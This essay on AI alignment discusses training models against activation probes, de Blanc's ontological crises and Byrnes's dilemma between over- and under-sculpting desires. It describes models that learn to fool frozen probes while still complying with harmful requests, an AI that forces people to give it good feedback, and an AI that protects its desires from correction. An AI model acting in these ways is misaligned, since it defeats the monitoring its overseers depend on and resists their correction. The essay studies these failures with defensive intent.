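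This is encouraging, but the comparison used one training run. Choosing the best of 32 also depends only on how the probes rank the continuations, so the test would miss a shift that raised or lowered every score by the same amount.

Drift was unlikely in this test for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning alone may change activations very little. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 between activations in base models and in versions trained only by reinforcement learning, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Second, Goodfire's reward never depended on the student's own activations, so the student had no incentive to change them. The test is therefore weak evidence about rewards computed from the learner's own activations.

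### When training pushes against the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the riskier arrangement, in which the training signal comes from probes on the activations of the model being trained. Gradients passed through the probes to update the model's weights. In one condition the probes stayed frozen. In another, the researchers updated the probes after every training step, using the current model's activations on the same labelled texts.

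The frozen probes' loss fell to zero, meaning they no longer detected anything harmful, but the models still complied with harmful requests.

Suppose, for example, that harmful answers produce the activations (1, 1), harmless ones produce (−1, −1), and the probe reads only the first number. Training can change the harmful answers to (−1, 1). The probe now scores them as harmless, but the second number still distinguishes them, and the behaviour can still depend on it. A probe refitted on the labelled texts will use the second number, and training then has to change that too.

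With continually updated probes, harmful compliance fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, a 14-billion-parameter model answered honestly under pressure on 47% of test questions, which rose to 63% with one linear probe and 75% with a set of them. The researchers think this is because the model's representations rotate and shift during training, and only the updated probes follow them.

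The results also bear on Nanda's worry that repeated retraining might produce a model that no probe can read. Probes fitted from scratch on the finished models detected dishonesty about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98–0.99 compared with 0.99 in the original model. This is evidence against the worry for models of this size and fairly short training runs, but the study leaves open what stronger optimisation would do.

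Goodfire's frozen probes worked while these failed because Goodfire also froze the network beneath its probes, so its student could raise the reward only by writing different text. If the network beneath a frozen probe is still learning, training can also raise the reward by changing the network's internal representations without changing the text.

### When the concept itself changes

None of these studies changes what the model believes about the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose beliefs change in a way that leaves its goal undefined. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. This is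 an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, or model of what exists, has changed and its goal was defined in the old one. The agent can't plan until it has some way to translate its goal into the new ontology.

Builders can avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it believes. An agent that only maximizes the number in its reward channel never has to reinterpret its goal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the number is only a stand-in for what the builders want, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces it.

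He proposes a translation instead. Let U be the value of each state in the old model, and let φ match each state in the new model to the old states that it resembles. Then

value of a new state = U(φ(new state))

To find φ, a program searches for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction. Translating a situation from either model into the other, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back should give nearly the right answer.

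De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or somewhere between. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each old end to the corresponding new one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The right end therefore keeps its value of 1 and the others stay at 0, as most people would expect.

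The correct translation is less clear when the goal is in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. The same map gives the fourth of the five squares a value of 1 and the new middle square a value of about 0.5. The programmers never considered a corridor with a middle square, so their specification doesn't determine whether 0.5 is right. The ends translate cleanly partly because the agent can see when it has reached them. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models, but the corridor example suggests that a goal tied to something observable is easier to carry over.

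### Why people still care about friends made of atoms

De Blanc notes that people face ontological crises too, and suggests finding out how they resolve them. Children learn at school that bodies are made of cells and cells of atoms, and no single atom seems to feel anything, yet most children go on caring about their friends.

Byrnes's account of the brain offers an explanation. A person who learns chemistry keeps the concept of a friend in pain because it is still by far the best way to predict what the friend will do, and the short-term predictor stays connected to that concept. The friend's face and voice also keep triggering the innate detectors, so each meeting retrains the predictor on whatever pattern now represents the friend. The detectors play the same role as the visible ends of the corridor.

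People can also deal with cases that their concepts don't cover. According to Byrnes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), people think about such a case from several angles, and their social drives respond each time, until they settle on how they feel about it.

School chemistry is a mild test, however. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* quotes a 2012 essay by Wei Dai, who doubts that even losing one's faith in God is a severe ontological crisis. The new picture still contains oneself, other people and ordinary matter. A picture containing only particles would be a much bigger change, and few people live by one, even if they accept the physics. Human care has survived many changes of belief, but hardly anyone has gone through the kind of change de Blanc describes. Byrnes expects most common-sense ideas of what is good to "shatter into dust under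 a better understanding of the world", though he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

He also thinks an illusion leads people to underestimate the problem for AI. "Human flourishing" is largely another way of saying "good". When someone asks whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they use their own drives to judge whether it seems good, so the concept appears to extend smoothly to every new case. An AI without such drives would have only the associations it had learned. Byrnes mentions helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist to lose their faith, which fits some associations of helpfulness and clashes with others. In stranger cases, the AI might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones it has no feelings about.

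One objection is that language models already answer questions about bizarre futures quite sensibly. Byrnes replies that such futures aren't new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Truly new situations still arise, just as today's world would be new to an ancient Egyptian.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay thinks that models such as Claude can already do something like what people do, using moral intuitions absorbed from text and training. The commenter also argues that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning. Hardly anybody before the eighteenth century felt drawn to utilitarianism, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally, but some people now feel strongly drawn to it because they have thought about it long enough. If so, revising a concept can extend care as well as erode it. This is less reassuring for a designer,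 because people who reason their way to new values have changed their goal in a way their ancestors might not have approved of.

### Byrnes's updating dilemma

Byrnes separates two kinds of learning in the brain. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala teaches someone a fact without changing their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it makes them want to do it again. He calls this second process "sculpting" because rewards gradually shape a learner's desires to match the reward function.

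Over-sculpting is fitting the learner's desires to the reward function so closely that the learner exploits the function's mistakes. For example, an AI rewarded through human feedback might learn to force people to give good feedback. Under-sculpting is stopping or limiting this fitting, so that the desires match the reward function only roughly. People under-sculpt their own desires when they refuse an addictive drug.

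Any system that trains a learner's reactions by labeling what is good or honest faces this dilemma. If the reactions keep learning from the labels, new technology or circumstances will eventually produce cases where the labels no longer match what the designer meant. The reactions will then learn the labels' mistakes and stop serving their purpose. If the reactions stop learning, the learner's understanding of the world will still change, and the reactions will no longer respond to what they were trained to detect.

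Under-sculpting has a further cost, which Byrnes considers minor. When desires closely match a reward function, people can study the function to predict some of what the learner will want. This is harder when the matching stops early, because the learner's desires then depend on the order of learning.

A learner can have both problems at once, although the two terms suggest a safe middle between them. If overseers rated a model's conversations every day but never looked at its scientific work, the model could learn every weakness in their ratings while its idea of honest science went uncorrected for years.

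The designer may not get to choose, because an AI that wants to bring about some distant outcome has a reason to keep its desires from changing. Byrnes compares it to a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. This helps if the AI's desires are good, but if they are bad, it prevents them from being corrected.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a parallel dilemma about values. If a designer doesn't lock in some of an AI's present values, such as that torture is bad, nobody can predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge. Locking them in prevents moral progress and may produce an AI that breaks when the world changes.

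Byrnes describes going back and forth, rejecting each option for its faults. He now thinks both dilemmas are facts of life that would apply to humanity's future even if nobody could build a human-level AI. If he must choose, he mostly prefers to let the learning continue, because people already live that way. He also expects a capable AI to look ahead and protect the values it cares about. He would have the AI help with research before anyone lets it transform the world, which would postpone some of the difficult cases but not all, since hard thinking about philosophy can revise concepts without any new technology.

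The comparison with human life supports continued learning only up to a point. People update their values at different times and under different influences, so others can resist one person's mistake. A developer that trains many copies of a model on the same labels passes any mistake in those labels to all of them.

Byrnes has also withdrawn part of his earlier case for pausing. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argued that he would refuse to destroy the distant aliens partly because his compassion stops updating when nobody is present, but he now says he overstated the connection. The key feature of that example is that the reward responds to a belief about the aliens' happiness. He says pausing alone leads to phobias and risk aversion.

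### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | If the learner re-encodes the concept | If the learner revises the concept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy reads the learner's text | The reward is unaffected, because the copy never changes | The copy judges new situations with old concepts | The copy can't read the learner's own state |
| Designers refit the probe on fixed examples | The probe follows the new encoding | The old labels leave new cases open | Every refit repeats the labels' mistakes |
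| The detector learns only when ground truth is present | The detector catches up whenever ground truth arrives | New cases get labels if something can check them | Mistakes persist wherever nothing can |

A frozen copy is the simplest protection against drift, and Goodfire's results show that it can work. It becomes less suitable as the learner advances. If the learner learns a new branch of chemistry, the copy will still score claims about it with the knowledge it had when it was frozen. The copy also can't distinguish lies from honest mistakes.

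Refitting the probe on fixed examples keeps the reward on the learner's own activations. The examples define the concept, so the direction that represents it can change without harm. When the concept itself is revised, however, the designer faces the same problem as the agent that wanted the third square. The old examples settle the familiar cases, but the probe also assigns values to new cases, and nobody chose those values. Adding new examples helps, but whoever labels them has to decide what the concept should now mean.

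The third remedy is Byrnes's proposal for the brain, in which the predictor for other people learns only while someone is there. How well this handles drift depends on how often ground truth is available. Suppose, for illustration, that a concept's direction rotates by one degree a day and that each contact with ground truth realigns the detector. With contact once a month, the detector's signal falls by at most about 13%. With contact every two months it falls by half, and after three months without contact it disappears. Most people meet other people daily, but an AI whose honesty somebody can verify only a few times a year would be much less well protected.

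The detector also needs a source of correction that is independent of its own output. Byrnes uses phobias to show the danger of lacking one, drawing on Scott Alexander's idea of a "trapped prior", a belief so strong that it shapes the evidence against it. If the mere idea of a spider causes strong arousal, the brain has no signal that a garden spider doesn't warrant that reaction. Thousands of encounters may fail to correct the reaction, and the person may need carefully designed exposure therapy.

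AI developers could copy the brain's rule by updating a probe only on cases that a reliable judge has checked. Goodfire suggests a similar approach for future work, using a more expensive verifier whenever the probe is unsure. Developers could then retrain the probe on the verifier's verdicts. But a probe that has drifted may be confidently wrong, so developers would also need to send the verifier a random sample of cases where the probe is confident.
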